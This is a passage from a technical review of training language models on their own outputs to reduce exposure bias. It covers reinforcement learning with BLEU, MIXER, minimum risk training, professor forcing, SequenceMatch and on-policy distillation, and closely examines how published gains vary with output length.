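Let r(y) be a score for a complete output y, such as its BLEU against a reference. Training should raise the average score of the texts the model writes. BLEU has no useful gradient of its own, because it depends on discrete words. The policy gradient avoids this problem by changing the probabilities of the texts instead. Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p,

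∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) × Σ_t ∇log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})]

In REINFORCE, the model generates a text, a program scores it, and the update makes every token in the text more probable in proportion to the score. Scheduled sampling lacks this signal. If a text goes wrong after "the", the model can learn from the score not to write "the" there, so training can lower the error rate e as well as raise the recovery rate r.

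The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two texts, which score 10 and 9. If z is the parameter that controls the choice and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the probability of the better text, the true gradient is p(1 − p) × (10 − 9) = 0.25. A single sample gives an estimate of either 10 × 0.5 = 5 or 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5. These average 0.25, but each is about 20 times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign.

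Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the scores fixes this. The estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), both 0.25. The average stays the same because the probabilities must sum to 1, so trying to raise every text's probability equally has no effect.

A fixed baseline can't remove the noise that comes from length. If the score is a sum of independent contributions from T tokens, the update for any one token includes noise from all the others. The variance of that noise grows in proportion to T while the signal stays the same size, so a text ten times as long needs about ten times as many samples for equally precise updates.

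Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. An untrained model chooses almost at random among about 10,000 words at each position, so it hardly ever writes a sentence worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, starts from a teacher-forced model and hands over the sentence from the end:

1. Train with teacher forcing for several passes through the data.
2. Keep the gold words and the usual loss for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. Let the model write those last words, and train them with REINFORCE.
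3. After more passes, extend the part that the model writes by another two or three words, and repeat until it writes the whole sentence.

The baseline is a small linear regression that predicts the final score from the network's state. The table gives the results with greedy decoding, in ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other tasks. In the "top-k mixture", the network reads a weighted mixture of its k most probable words.

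| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Top-k mixture | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER came first on every task, but the headlines averaged only about 10 words, so errors had little room to compound. Part of the gain comes from training on the test metric. When Ranzato and colleagues rewarded ROUGE on the headlines, the model scored 5.80 BLEU, below the 8.16 for teacher forcing, even though it had trained on its own prefixes. When they rewarded BLEU, it scored 9.32 BLEU and 15.1 ROUGE, so some of the improvement carried over to the other metric.

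Minimum risk training reduces the noise by comparing many outputs for the same source. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference. They then minimised the risk

Σ_y Q(y) Δ(y), with Q(y) = P(y|X)^α / Σ_y′ P(y′|X)^α

where P(y|X) is the model's probability for translation y of source X, and Δ(y) is minus its BLEU score. In their example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a risk of −0.50. Moving the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the risk to −0.83.

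Shen and colleagues found that setting the exponent α to 0.005 worked well and that 0.1 made translation much worse. At 0.005, a candidate that is a thousand times less probable than another still gets 97% of its weight, so the comparison includes nearly all the samples. The gradient raises the probability of candidates that score better than the weighted average, which acts as a built-in baseline, and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

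Minimum risk training improved a recurrent network's scores over teacher forcing by 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU points on five Chinese-to-English test sets, by 1.4 points for English-to-French and by 1.6 for English-to-German. The choice of score to reward also mattered. Rewarding a lower edit rate improved that rate from 60.85 to 53.83 on validation data but left BLEU at 30.14, slightly below the 30.48 of teacher forcing. Rewarding BLEU improved both. Both versions trained on prefixes the model had generated, so better handling of such prefixes can't fully explain the gain in BLEU. The improvement wasn't just an artefact of BLEU, however. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system wrote them, and each preferred minimum risk training in just over half the cases and teacher forcing in about a quarter.

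Reinforcement learning for current language models works on the same principle but often replaces BLEU with a model of human preferences or a program that checks the answer. A checker suits long outputs because it can score an answer without specifying the right next word after a mistake. If a model makes an error in a calculation, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces the whole text, including both the correction and the error, until comparison with cleaner solutions lowers the error's probability.

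A reward for success is also useless when the model never succeeds. With a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 100 attempts contains no success about 90% of the time, and such a group provides no training signal. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a competent starting model, as MIXER did.

### Comparing the model's text with real text

*Professor Forcing*, by Alex Lamb and five co-authors, describes a way to train a recurrent network without a score or a teacher model. The network runs in two modes, on gold text (teacher-forced) and on its own output (free-running). A second network, the discriminator, reads the hidden states from a run and estimates which mode produced them. The recurrent network is trained both to minimise its usual loss on gold text and to produce free-running states that the discriminator classifies as teacher-forced.

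The two networks can easily get out of balance, so Lamb and colleagues used the discriminator's signal only when the discriminator was more than 75% accurate, and they stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy exceeded 99%. The full procedure took three times as long as teacher forcing.

Professor forcing was tested on a handwriting model that trained on gold sequences of 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, and then generated sequences of 1,000. Volunteers preferred its output in 77% of 768 comparisons. In a test on recordings of chanting monks, with sequences of 4,000 sound samples, listeners rated professor forcing 2.20 out of 3 and teacher forcing 1.30. Professor forcing made no difference on word-level text, or on speech when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps.

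We would expect this pattern if the method reduced compounding error. In the handwriting comparison, however, the professor forcing model generated 1,000-step sequences during training, whereas the baseline never went beyond 50 steps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training at the longer length, which longer gold sequences might also have provided.

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, make a similar comparison without a discriminator. Let ℓ(a|s) be the model's raw score for token a after text s. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary training leaves their overall level free. SequenceMatch uses that level as a rating of the text so far:

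V(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(a|s)

The implied reward for adding token a to text s is ℓ(a|s) − γV(s′), where s′ is the resulting text and γ is a discount factor below 1. Training raises this reward on real text and lowers it on text the model wrote, with a squared penalty that keeps the values from growing too large. This approximately minimises a χ² divergence between real text and an equal mixture of real and model-written text. Unlike the usual loss, this loss penalises the model for generating text that people would not write.

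Some wrong tokens have no good continuation, so Cundy and Ermon also gave the model a backspace action that deletes the last token. In the two-state model, this provides a direct way back from the bad state to the good one. To show the model how to use it, they occasionally inserted a random token followed by a backspace into the training text. Backspacing adds little computation during generation because the program only has to discard the stored results for the deleted token.

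They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B by training only low-rank adapters (small added sets of weights) and the output layer. For open-ended text, the model continued 256-token prompts for another 256 tokens. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human ones, and the best score is 1.

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Teacher forcing with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
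| Penalty for repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

Backspace alone didn't help, so the gain came from the new loss or from combining it with backspace. The scores have uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.03, measured by repeated sampling, not repeated training. The advantage over teacher forcing is therefore fairly convincing for these particular models, but the advantage over the repetition penalty is not.

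Cundy and Ermon's method raised multiplication accuracy from 49% with teacher forcing to 53% or 56%, depending on how often the training data contained inserted errors. In a small, direct test of recovery, they also started four addition and subtraction answers with wrong digits. The model deleted the wrong digits every time and reached the correct answer in three cases.

### A teacher that labels the student's own text

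In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The ordinary version uses a fixed set of texts, so the student never practises on its own output. Generalised knowledge distillation, from Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, adds the student's texts:

L = (1 − λ) E_dataset[D(y)] + λ E_student[D(y)]

D(y) is the distance between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions, averaged over all positions in the output y. A step of training works as follows:

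1. With probability λ, let the student write outputs for a batch of prompts. Otherwise, take outputs from the dataset.
2. Run the teacher over these outputs and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The fraction λ plays much the same role as p. Raising it from 0 to 1 moves training from prefixes taken entirely from the dataset to prefixes generated entirely by the student. But λ chooses between whole texts instead of mixing tokens within a text as p does, much like the single coin flip per caption that Bengio and colleagues tried.

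The per-caption version of scheduled sampling did badly, but its targets still came from the gold caption. In distillation on the student's own outputs, the teacher provides targets that fit whatever the student generated. If the student generates "We should abide", the teacher conditions on those words and gives most of its probability to "by", although the reference has "comply with". The teacher corresponds to the expert in DAgger and can label any prefix in one parallel pass. As in scheduled sampling, no gradient flows through the sampling.

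The measure of distance between teacher and student affects what a small student learns. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. One student spreads its probability too widely, at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another concentrates on one good word, at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The forward divergence, KL(teacher‖student), is 0.22 for the first student and 1.61 for the second, so it is lower for the student that covers both good words. The reverse divergence, KL(student‖teacher), is 0.88 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so it is lower for the student that rarely picks the bad word. Training with reverse divergence therefore reduces variety but makes bad words less likely, which could matter when one bad word spoils a long output.

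Agarwal and colleagues tested students of 77 to 800 million parameters with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, all from the T5 family. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school mathematics. These ratios can make a small difference look large. In translation, the 250-million-parameter student started at 26.98 BLEU and the teacher scored 28, so matching the teacher would have added only about one point.

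The tests of λ are more informative about exposure bias because the teacher supplies the labels in every run. In summarisation and translation, using the student's texts for all or half of the training data consistently beat training on the dataset alone. In mathematics, training only on the student's texts worked best, and results generally improved as their share rose above 25%.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes. The mathematics dataset had about 5,300 worked solutions, and training lasted 40,000 steps of 32 examples. A student with λ = 0 would therefore train on each solution about 240 times, while a student with λ = 1 trains on newly generated ones. Some of the λ = 1 student's advantage may come from less overfitting, and a control with fresh solutions from the teacher would help separate the two effects. The outputs were also short, at most 64 tokens for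 summaries, 80 for translations and 320 for mathematics.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. In a self-distillation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of the same 800-million-parameter model. The teacher had already trained on the mathematics problems and solved 20.5% of the test set, while the student solved 14.4% before distillation. Students distilled in several ways outperformed the teacher, and those trained on their own text did best. The gains can't have come from a larger model, but they did require a teacher already trained on the task.

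The quality of a teacher's labels depends on how well it models the student's text. Like the student, the teacher was trained mostly on competent writing, so a garbled prefix may be as far from its training data as from the student's. The teacher may also continue a mistake instead of correcting it. If a student writes that 7 × 8 is 54, a good prediction of the next line might well use 54. Agarwal and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from students that already write adequate answers. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the teacher's distribution to correct poor text that the student writes early in training.

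### Mixed labels without student sampling

Generating the student's texts takes time, and Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, argue that much of the benefit is available without it. Their student reads only the teacher's texts and learns from two kinds of label. A soft label is the teacher's full distribution over the next token, and a hard label is the one token the teacher actually wrote. The loss is

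w × soft loss + (1 − w) × hard loss

The mixture worsened the student's predictions on the teacher's text but improved its benchmark results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a drop in exposure bias, which they define as the student's distance from the teacher on the student's own prefixes minus the same distance on the teacher's prefixes. In their measurements, this difference shrank by more than the student's fit to the teacher's text worsened.

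Their theory divides a text into bridges, where the next token must be exact, and gardens, where many tokens would do. Changing a plus to a minus in a derivation ruins what follows, while writing "great" for "excellent" seldom matters. To measure this, they let the teacher write but force it to use token a after prefix s. The student's extra loss on the resulting texts, per visit to s, is κ(a|s). The bound is then

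exposure bias ≤ E[Σ_a κ(a|s) × |p_S(a|s) − p_T(a|s)| + C × d(s)²]

The average is over the teacher's prefixes, p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and d(s) is the sum of |p_S − p_T| over all tokens. A small disagreement about a token with a high κ can therefore add more to the bound than a large disagreement about a harmless synonym. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability, which should help on bridges, while soft labels preserve the variety that suits gardens.

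The proof of the bound assumes that κ is never negative. But by the proof's own formula, κ averages zero over the teacher's choices at each prefix, so if it is positive for some choices, it must be negative for others. Using the absolute value of κ would repair this step.

The constant C is a bigger problem. It grows with the square of the output length and with 1/β², where β is the smallest probability that any token may have. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, β is at most 0.00001. For a 1,000-token output, C is then at least 5 × 10^15 times the largest possible loss. Exposure bias can never exceed that loss, so the bound gives no meaningful figure for a real model, though it is useful for thinking about which tokens matter.

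The experiments are more persuasive. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one as the student, the average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 51.9 with soft labels, 52.5 with hard labels and 53.6 with a fixed mixture. Relying more on hard labels where the teacher was confident gave 53.8, and reversing that rule gave 51.8, so it seems to matter where each kind of label is used. The best version, which adds a term adapted from SequenceMatch to the hard loss, reached 55.2. But soft labels with ordinary entropy regularisation, which treats bridges and gardens alike, reached 54.5, about four-fifths of the best version's gain over soft labels alone.

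The abstract reports better results than on-policy distillation. This was true of that pair of models, where a fixed mixture scored 53.5 in a later comparison and on-policy training with soft labels scored 52.8. It was not true of the other three pairs:

| Teacher and student | Soft labels, teacher's text | Mixed labels, teacher's text | Soft labels, on-policy | Mixed labels, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
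| Llama 3, 8B to 1B (reasoning) | 23.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 1.5B (code) | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B (code) | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 50.2 |

Soft labels on text the student generated (on-policy) beat mixed labels on the teacher's text by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and combining the two methods did best. Mixed labels alone gave most of the gain with less compute.

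### Cost, stability and current use

Estimates of how much extra computation on-policy distillation requires vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues found that training on mathematics took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation when outputs were sampled from the student as when they were fixed. Wang and colleagues measured 147.8 seconds per step for on-policy training, 14.1 for soft labels and 15.2 for mixed labels, and they claim a 9.7-fold speedup for mixed labels over on-policy training.

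The on-policy runs used the student's text in only about 30% of steps. If the other steps took 14.1 seconds, each step with student text took about 460 seconds. Longer outputs and bigger models explain some of that time, but software built for fast generation might reduce it considerably. The 9.7-fold figure therefore describes one setup and may not hold for on-policy training in general.

SequenceMatch saves time by storing generated texts and using each about eight times, so the model trains partly on an older version's mistakes. Even so, a training step took 8.1 seconds with a context of 1,024 tokens, compared with 1.5 seconds for teacher forcing. The table compares each method's resource use with that of similar training without sampling, except in the last row, where the baseline is soft labels alone.

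| Method | What it needs | Relative training time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | A reference and a score | About 1.5 | Improving the score without improving the text |
| Professor forcing | A discriminator | 3 | Imbalance between the two networks |
| SequenceMatch | Real text | Under 2 for arithmetic, 5.4 for longer text | A more complicated loss, with little testing so far |
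| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probabilities | About 2 to 10 | Poor labels on poor student text |
| Mixed labels | A teacher's probabilities | 1.1 | No practice on the student's own text |

On-policy distillation is generally more stable than reinforcement learning because every token gets its own target. Agarwal and colleagues contrast it with MiniLLM, a distillation method that uses a policy gradient and needs several extra measures to counter noisy updates, reward exploitation and a bias in output length. However, reinforcement learning doesn't need a better model to imitate, which matters most to developers whose model is already the strongest available.

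Training with a reward can also be combined with distillation from a teacher. Agarwal and colleagues trained summarisers with a reward for factual consistency while keeping them close to a teacher. The summaries were more consistent with the articles than the teacher's, and ROUGE-2 also improved. Giving more weight to the teacher raised ROUGE-2 further but reduced the gain in consistency.

Reinforcement learning is the most clearly established of these methods in current practice. Agarwal and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as a widely used recipe, and in the second stage the model learns from its own complete outputs. For on-policy distillation, Wang and colleagues cite the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models Alibaba released in 2025. MIXER, professor forcing and SequenceMatch appear to remain research methods, though developers publish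 too little about their strongest models to be sure.

Supervised fine-tuning normally still uses teacher forcing. In a position paper, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained this way never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and they propose giving more weight to tokens that correct an error. Their objection is strongest for models whose training ends with fine-tuning. A model that has also gone through reinforcement learning has trained extensively on its own text, so its long outputs can't show how well teacher forcing alone would have worked.

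## Gains by output length in translation, summarisation and speech

If training on a model's own output reduces compounding error, it should help long outputs more than short ones, whereas a general improvement to the model should help about equally at every length. Researchers have published enough results by length to check this, though few designed their experiments to test it.

The two-state model shows what pattern to look for. For a model with an error rate e of 0.01 and a recovery rate r of 0.05, we can compare doubling r to 0.10 with lowering e to 0.008.

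| Output length in tokens | Bad tokens before | Share removed by doubling r | Share removed by lowering e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 13% | 20% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 22% | 19% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 35% | 18% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 41% | 18% |
| 500 | 16.1% | 45% | 17% |

As outputs get longer, better recovery removes a growing share of the bad tokens, whereas a lower error rate removes a little under a fifth at almost any length. Both gains grow in percentage points, because longer outputs have a higher percentage of bad tokens in the first place. Doubling r removes 0.6 points at 10 tokens and 7.2 at 500, while lowering e removes 0.9 and 2.8. A gain in points that rises with length is therefore not enough to show better recovery. The gain must also rise relative to the baseline's errors at the same length, which hardly any published comparison reports.

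Most of the rise happens early because a bad stretch in this example lasts only 20 tokens on average. Translations of 10 to 100 words are long enough for a test if recovery takes tens of tokens rather than thousands.

### Translation by sentence length

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by length. Their position schedules replace more gold tokens later in the sentence. The English–German validation set has only about 3,000 sentences, too few to cover every length, so they used training data instead. They sorted the sentence pairs by English source length into ten bins, each ten words wide, and translated 1,000 pairs from each.

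Ordinary scheduled sampling improved on teacher forcing by about the same amount at every length. The position schedule's gain grew with length and exceeded 1.0 BLEU between 80 and 100 words. Taken at face value, these results show that ordinary scheduled sampling helps at all lengths and that the position schedule reduces compounding error.

The models had already trained on these sentences, so the scores partly measure how well the models remember them. Training used about 32,800 tokens per step for 400,000 steps, which at 30 tokens a sentence is nearly 100 passes through the 4.5 million pairs. Long English sentences are also harder to interpret, so the bins differ in source difficulty as well as output length.

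The position schedule also alters long sentences far more than short ones. With Liu and colleagues' setting, the average replacement probability p is 5% over a 10-token sentence and about 35% over a 90-token one. If replacing tokens improves training for any reason, long sentences will get most of the benefit under this schedule. A fair comparison would use the same p for short and long sentences. Ordinary scheduled sampling does this, and its gains were even across lengths.

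The rise is also smaller than it sounds. The position schedule gained 0.93 points overall on the normal test set, so a gain of just over 1.0 in the longest bins would hardly exceed the average, although test and training sentences aren't strictly comparable. Lin and colleagues later got much smaller overall gains from the released code and did not break them down by length.

In Liu and colleagues' work on confidence-aware sampling, the gain over teacher forcing also grew with length and again exceeded 1.0 BLEU between 80 and 100 words. This schedule doesn't depend directly on position, so heavier replacement in long sentences is a less likely explanation. But the 10,000 sentences again came from the training data, and the method had gained 1.01 BLEU on the normal test set. The full method also feeds the model random words, so the gain may not come from training on the model's own predictions.

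BLEU can exaggerate small problems at these lengths. If translations are too short overall, it multiplies the score by exp(1 − reference length/output length). If the baseline's translations of long sentences are 4% too short, a score that would have been 28 drops by about 1.1 points. A method could produce the whole gain just by making the model stop at the right place.

Zhang and colleagues compared training with their sentence oracle to teacher forcing on a recurrent network, dividing a Chinese–English test set by source length. The oracle did better in every length bin, with the largest gains for sentences of 11 to 20, 41 to 50 and 71 to 80 words. They attribute the gains on long sentences to less overcorrection, reasoning that a long translation is less likely to match the reference word for word.

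The large gain at 11 to 20 words doesn't fit the idea that the method mainly repairs accumulated errors. The samples are also small, since the 919 test sentences average about 115 per bin across eight bins, and the longest bins probably have far fewer. Zhang and colleagues limited training sentences to 50 words, so the 71-to-80 bin tests lengths the model never trained on. A gain there could come from better handling of unfamiliar lengths.

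### Summaries and model size

Duckworth and colleagues guessed that output length might explain why their method failed to improve English-to-German translation, since the tasks on which it had worked, such as dialogue and summarisation, have much longer outputs. Their summarisation results allow a partial check of this guess.

The task was to write the text of a Wikipedia article from its references and related documents. The small model had a limit of 500 tokens and the large one had a limit of 1,500. Both used teacher forcing for the first half of training and p = 0.5 for the second. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores.

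| Model and limit | Decoding | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters, 500 tokens | Beam search | 24.74 | 25.19 | +0.45 |
| 60 million parameters, 500 tokens | Greedy | 20.18 | 22.09 | +1.91 |
| 210 million parameters, 1,500 tokens | Beam search | 30.98 | 30.35 | −0.63 |
| 210 million parameters, 1,500 tokens | Greedy | 29.25 | 29.42 | +0.17 |

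Contrary to the prediction, the method did worse at the longer limit with either decoding rule. ROUGE-L changed in the same direction as ROUGE-2 in all four rows. But length was not the only difference. The larger model had 3.5 times as many parameters, trained for twice as many steps, and could take in three times as much source text, because the limits apply to the input too. Duckworth and colleagues give the limits but not the actual lengths of the summaries.

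Model size explains their results at least as well as length does. With the best settings, scheduled sampling improved the dialogue model, the image model and the small summariser, which all have 60 million parameters or fewer. It did not improve the translation model or the large summariser under beam search, which both have about 210 million. The large summariser also had less to gain. When the summarisers were trained with teacher forcing, switching from beam search to greedy decoding lowered the small model's ROUGE-2 score by 4.56 points but the large one's by only 1.73. Testing a small model with the 1,500-token limit and a large one with the 500-token limit would have separated the effects of size and length.

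In their work on position schedules, Liu and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the dataset. They fine-tuned ProphetNet, a large pre-trained summariser, on two collections of news. Gigaword requires a one-line headline. The summaries in CNN/DailyMail average more than 64 tokens, and over 90% of them are longer than 50. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, which count matching single words, with the change from teacher forcing in brackets:

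| Training | Gigaword | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 39.59 | 44.08 |
| Target denoising | 39.68 (+0.09) | 43.98 (−0.10) |
| Ordinary scheduled sampling | 39.77 (+0.18) | 43.47 (−0.61) |
| Position schedule | 40.11 (+0.52) | 44.20 (+0.12) |
| Composite schedule | 40.01 (+0.42) | 44.40 (+0.32) |

All four methods did worse, relative to teacher forcing, on CNN/DailyMail's longer summaries than on Gigaword's headlines. Even the position-based schedules, which Liu and colleagues designed for long outputs, gained less on the longer summaries. These results don't support the prediction that gains grow with output length, but they don't isolate the effect of length either, because CNN/DailyMail has only 0.3 million training examples and Gigaword has 3.8 million.

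Liu and colleagues suspect that ordinary scheduled sampling did badly on CNN/DailyMail because it replaces late tokens no more often than early ones, which leaves the model unprepared for the later part of a summary. The settings they list make this hard to believe. With their default inverse sigmoid schedule and k = 15,000, the chance of replacing a token averages less than 1% over 100,000 training steps and reaches 5% at the last step. Under the composite schedule, the chance at position 64 would then be 0.3%, even at the end of training.

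If those settings are correct, both models trained almost entirely on gold tokens, so replaced tokens could hardly explain the 0.93-point gap between them. If the paper lists the wrong settings, readers need the right ones to judge the explanation. Either way, the most quoted evidence for position schedules on longer texts needs repeating, preferably with several runs, because the summarisation scores have no measure of spread.

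### Speech synthesis

Speech should be a better test, because even a short recording takes hundreds of tokens. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference in LM-Based TTS Models*, put the usual rate at 50 to 100 tokens a second. They fine-tuned two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice and CosyVoice2, with a method close to multi-pass scheduled sampling. The main differences are that their method puts gold tokens back at the beginning of the sequence instead of at random positions, and sums the losses from all passes. The extra passes stop early if the model predicts the end of the speech in the wrong place, and later steps allow more passes once it has predicted the end correctly for several steps in a row.

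Training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as teacher forcing. The table gives word error rates for speech from models fine-tuned in each way.

| Model | Test set | Teacher forcing | Multi-pass training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | LibriSpeech | 8.17% | 5.38% | 34% |
| CosyVoice2 | LibriSpeech | 6.23% | 4.21% | 32% |
| CosyVoice | Seed-TTS | 6.54% | 6.34% | 3% |
| CosyVoice2 | Seed-TTS | 4.83% | 4.64% | 4% |

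The Seed-TTS recordings all last less than 10 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the gain was small. The rise in relative gain from 3% to 34% is what better recovery would produce, and it supports the prediction more strongly than any other result in these studies.

However, length is a poor explanation for so large a difference. Recordings in the standard LibriSpeech test set average only about seven seconds, so many are no longer than those in Seed-TTS. The fine-tuning data also came from LibriSpeech, whereas the Seed-TTS recordings came from another collection. The teacher-forced models were fine-tuned on the same data, so familiarity with LibriSpeech can't explain the gain by itself. But a method that simply learned more from that data would also show most of its benefit on LibriSpeech. Sorting the recordings within each set by duration would have shown whether the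 gain depends on length, but the paper doesn't include this analysis.

The training procedure gives the model little practice with long chains of errors. Zhang and colleagues tested maximum settings of two, four and six repeated passes, so the predictions build on one another only a few levels deep, whereas ten seconds of speech at their rate takes at least 500 tokens. Without the gold tokens at the beginning, the word error rate was 7.25%, worse than with teacher forcing. With the full method, the model predicted more tokens correctly on both gold prefixes and its own, which is a general improvement. The gap between the two also narrowed, which is some direct evidence of less exposure bias.

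Another positive result without a breakdown by length comes from speech translation. Fang and Feng (2023) combined scheduled sampling with a loss that brings a model's predictions from speech closer to its predictions from text. They report significant improvements in all eight translation directions of MuST-C, a collection of recorded talks. Their method also gives difficult words more weight, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the sampling.

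### When errors grow for another reason

A steep rise in errors along an output doesn't prove that the errors compound. In *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, Lim, Woo and Kim (2026) tested VoXtream2, a text-to-speech model trained on 50-second clips, by having it read texts aloud for up to four minutes. They measured the word error rate in 10-second windows. The rate rose from 2.7% in the first window to 11.2% between 40 and 50 seconds and then stayed high, as one might expect if errors compounded.

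The main cause was the numbering of positions. A 50-second clip has 625 frames, and in training the last positions came up only when little text was left to read. During long readings, the model sped up sharply as it approached position 625 and skipped words. The program normally discards most of the older frames at that point, so the loss of context could also have caused the errors. To separate the two causes, Lim and colleagues postponed the discarding to position 900. The word error rate still jumped at position 625, from 7.3% to 49.8%, and it changed little when the program discarded the old frames.

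Limiting the window to 375 frames kept the model from reaching the troublesome positions and cut the overall word error rate from 8.63% to 4.82% without retraining. Strengthening the model's attention to the sample of the target voice cut it further, to 3.58%. With both changes, the rate stayed between 3.4% and 4.0% for three and a half minutes. A smaller window also removes earlier mistakes from the context sooner, so it may have reduced some of the compounding of errors. But shrinking the window further, to 250 frames, raised the error rate to 6.51%.

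Qwen3-TTS, a model with long recordings in its training data, kept its word error rate between 1.3% and 2.3% over the same period, but the similarity of its voice to the sample fell from 0.78 to 0.56. Compounding is a plausible cause, since each stretch of speech becomes part of the context for the next and small changes in the voice can add up. In VoXtream2, the stronger attention to the original sample almost stopped the drift. A study of Qwen3-TTS that measured only word errors would find hardly any accumulation, despite the large change in the voice.

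### A retriever trained on its own choices

Longer contexts can also make it harmful to train a model on its own predictions. *S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) studies a model that searches a long document for relevant passages, choosing one at a time. Each choice is added to the input for the next, so the earlier choices act as a prefix. In the main test, the model needs three facts to answer questions such as "Where was the apple before the bathroom?"

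Hu and Ji compared training a model on its own earlier choices with training it on the correct ones. With 100 passages to search, the model trained on its own choices failed at the first step 0.4% of the time and found all the facts in 99.4% of cases. With 400,000 passages, about 10 million tokens, its first-step failure rate rose to 10% and the share of cases where it found all the facts fell to 88.0%. A matched model trained on correct choices failed at the first step less than 3% of the time. At the length used in training, the two approaches differed by only about 0.04 in the share of fully correct searches.

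The failures at the first step are the most informative because exposure bias can't cause them, as the model has made no earlier choices. Hu and Ji blame noisy supervision, since after a wrong choice during training, the next target no longer follows from the search so far. This is the same problem as the mismatched targets in scheduled sampling, and it seems to have made the model generally worse at telling the right passage from similar ones.

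The result is only weak evidence about compounding error over long outputs, because the output is always three choices and only the input grows. It does show that scheduled sampling can reduce performance slightly at the training length and much more under harder conditions, so tests on short examples alone could miss the problem.

### Regularisation and other explanations

Noise accounts for much of the gain in translation, as it did in captioning. Two papers by Liu and colleagues allow a larger comparison, because both test ordinary scheduled sampling alongside target denoising, which replaces some input tokens with random words from the same sentence. Each paper covers three language pairs and two model sizes. Over these twelve comparisons, some of which apparently share the same runs, both methods gained an average of 0.56 BLEU over teacher forcing.

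Individual scores vary a good deal. For the larger English–German model, target denoising scored 29.68 in the paper on position and 29.18 in the paper on confidence. But the results show no sign that the model's own predictions work better overall than random words. In the ablation for confidence-aware sampling, random words at uniformly chosen positions scored 27.75 on validation data, ordinary scheduled sampling scored 27.64, and teacher forcing scored 27.10.

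Another result from that paper suggests that a harder training task is useful in itself. The translation model stopped improving beyond four decoder layers with teacher forcing, but kept improving up to six with confidence-aware sampling, which includes the random words. The altered inputs may have given the extra layers something to learn, which need not involve recovering from mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the random noise in their oracle as regularisation. They found that training the model repeatedly on its own results without noise made it converge quickly and overfit, and they credit their method's success to both the sampling and the noise. In speech synthesis, *Continuous-Token Diffusion for Speaker-Referenced TTS in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes blanking out random frames of the earlier audio during training, without feeding in any predictions, to make long recordings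 more stable. If blank frames work as well as realistic mistakes, the benefit comes from making the model depend less on its recent output.

Regularisation could even produce gains that grow with length. Very long sentences are rare in most translation data, so a model is likely to overfit them more, and regularisation would then help most with new sentences of that length. A study that finds gains rising with length therefore needs to compare them with a noise control at every length, not just on average scores.

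The decoding rule also affects the size of the gain. In Duckworth and colleagues' smaller summariser, scheduled sampling helped more than four times as much under greedy decoding as under beam search. Beam search can drop a partial text that starts badly, so it already avoids some of the errors that scheduled sampling is meant to address. A large gain under greedy decoding may therefore disappear in a system that uses beam search, even though the model may still have become better at recovering from its errors.

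Word-overlap scores are also poor at detecting the problems that are likely in long outputs. ROUGE-1 gives a summary the same score even if its words are shuffled. A text could become incoherent halfway through and still contain most of the expected words.

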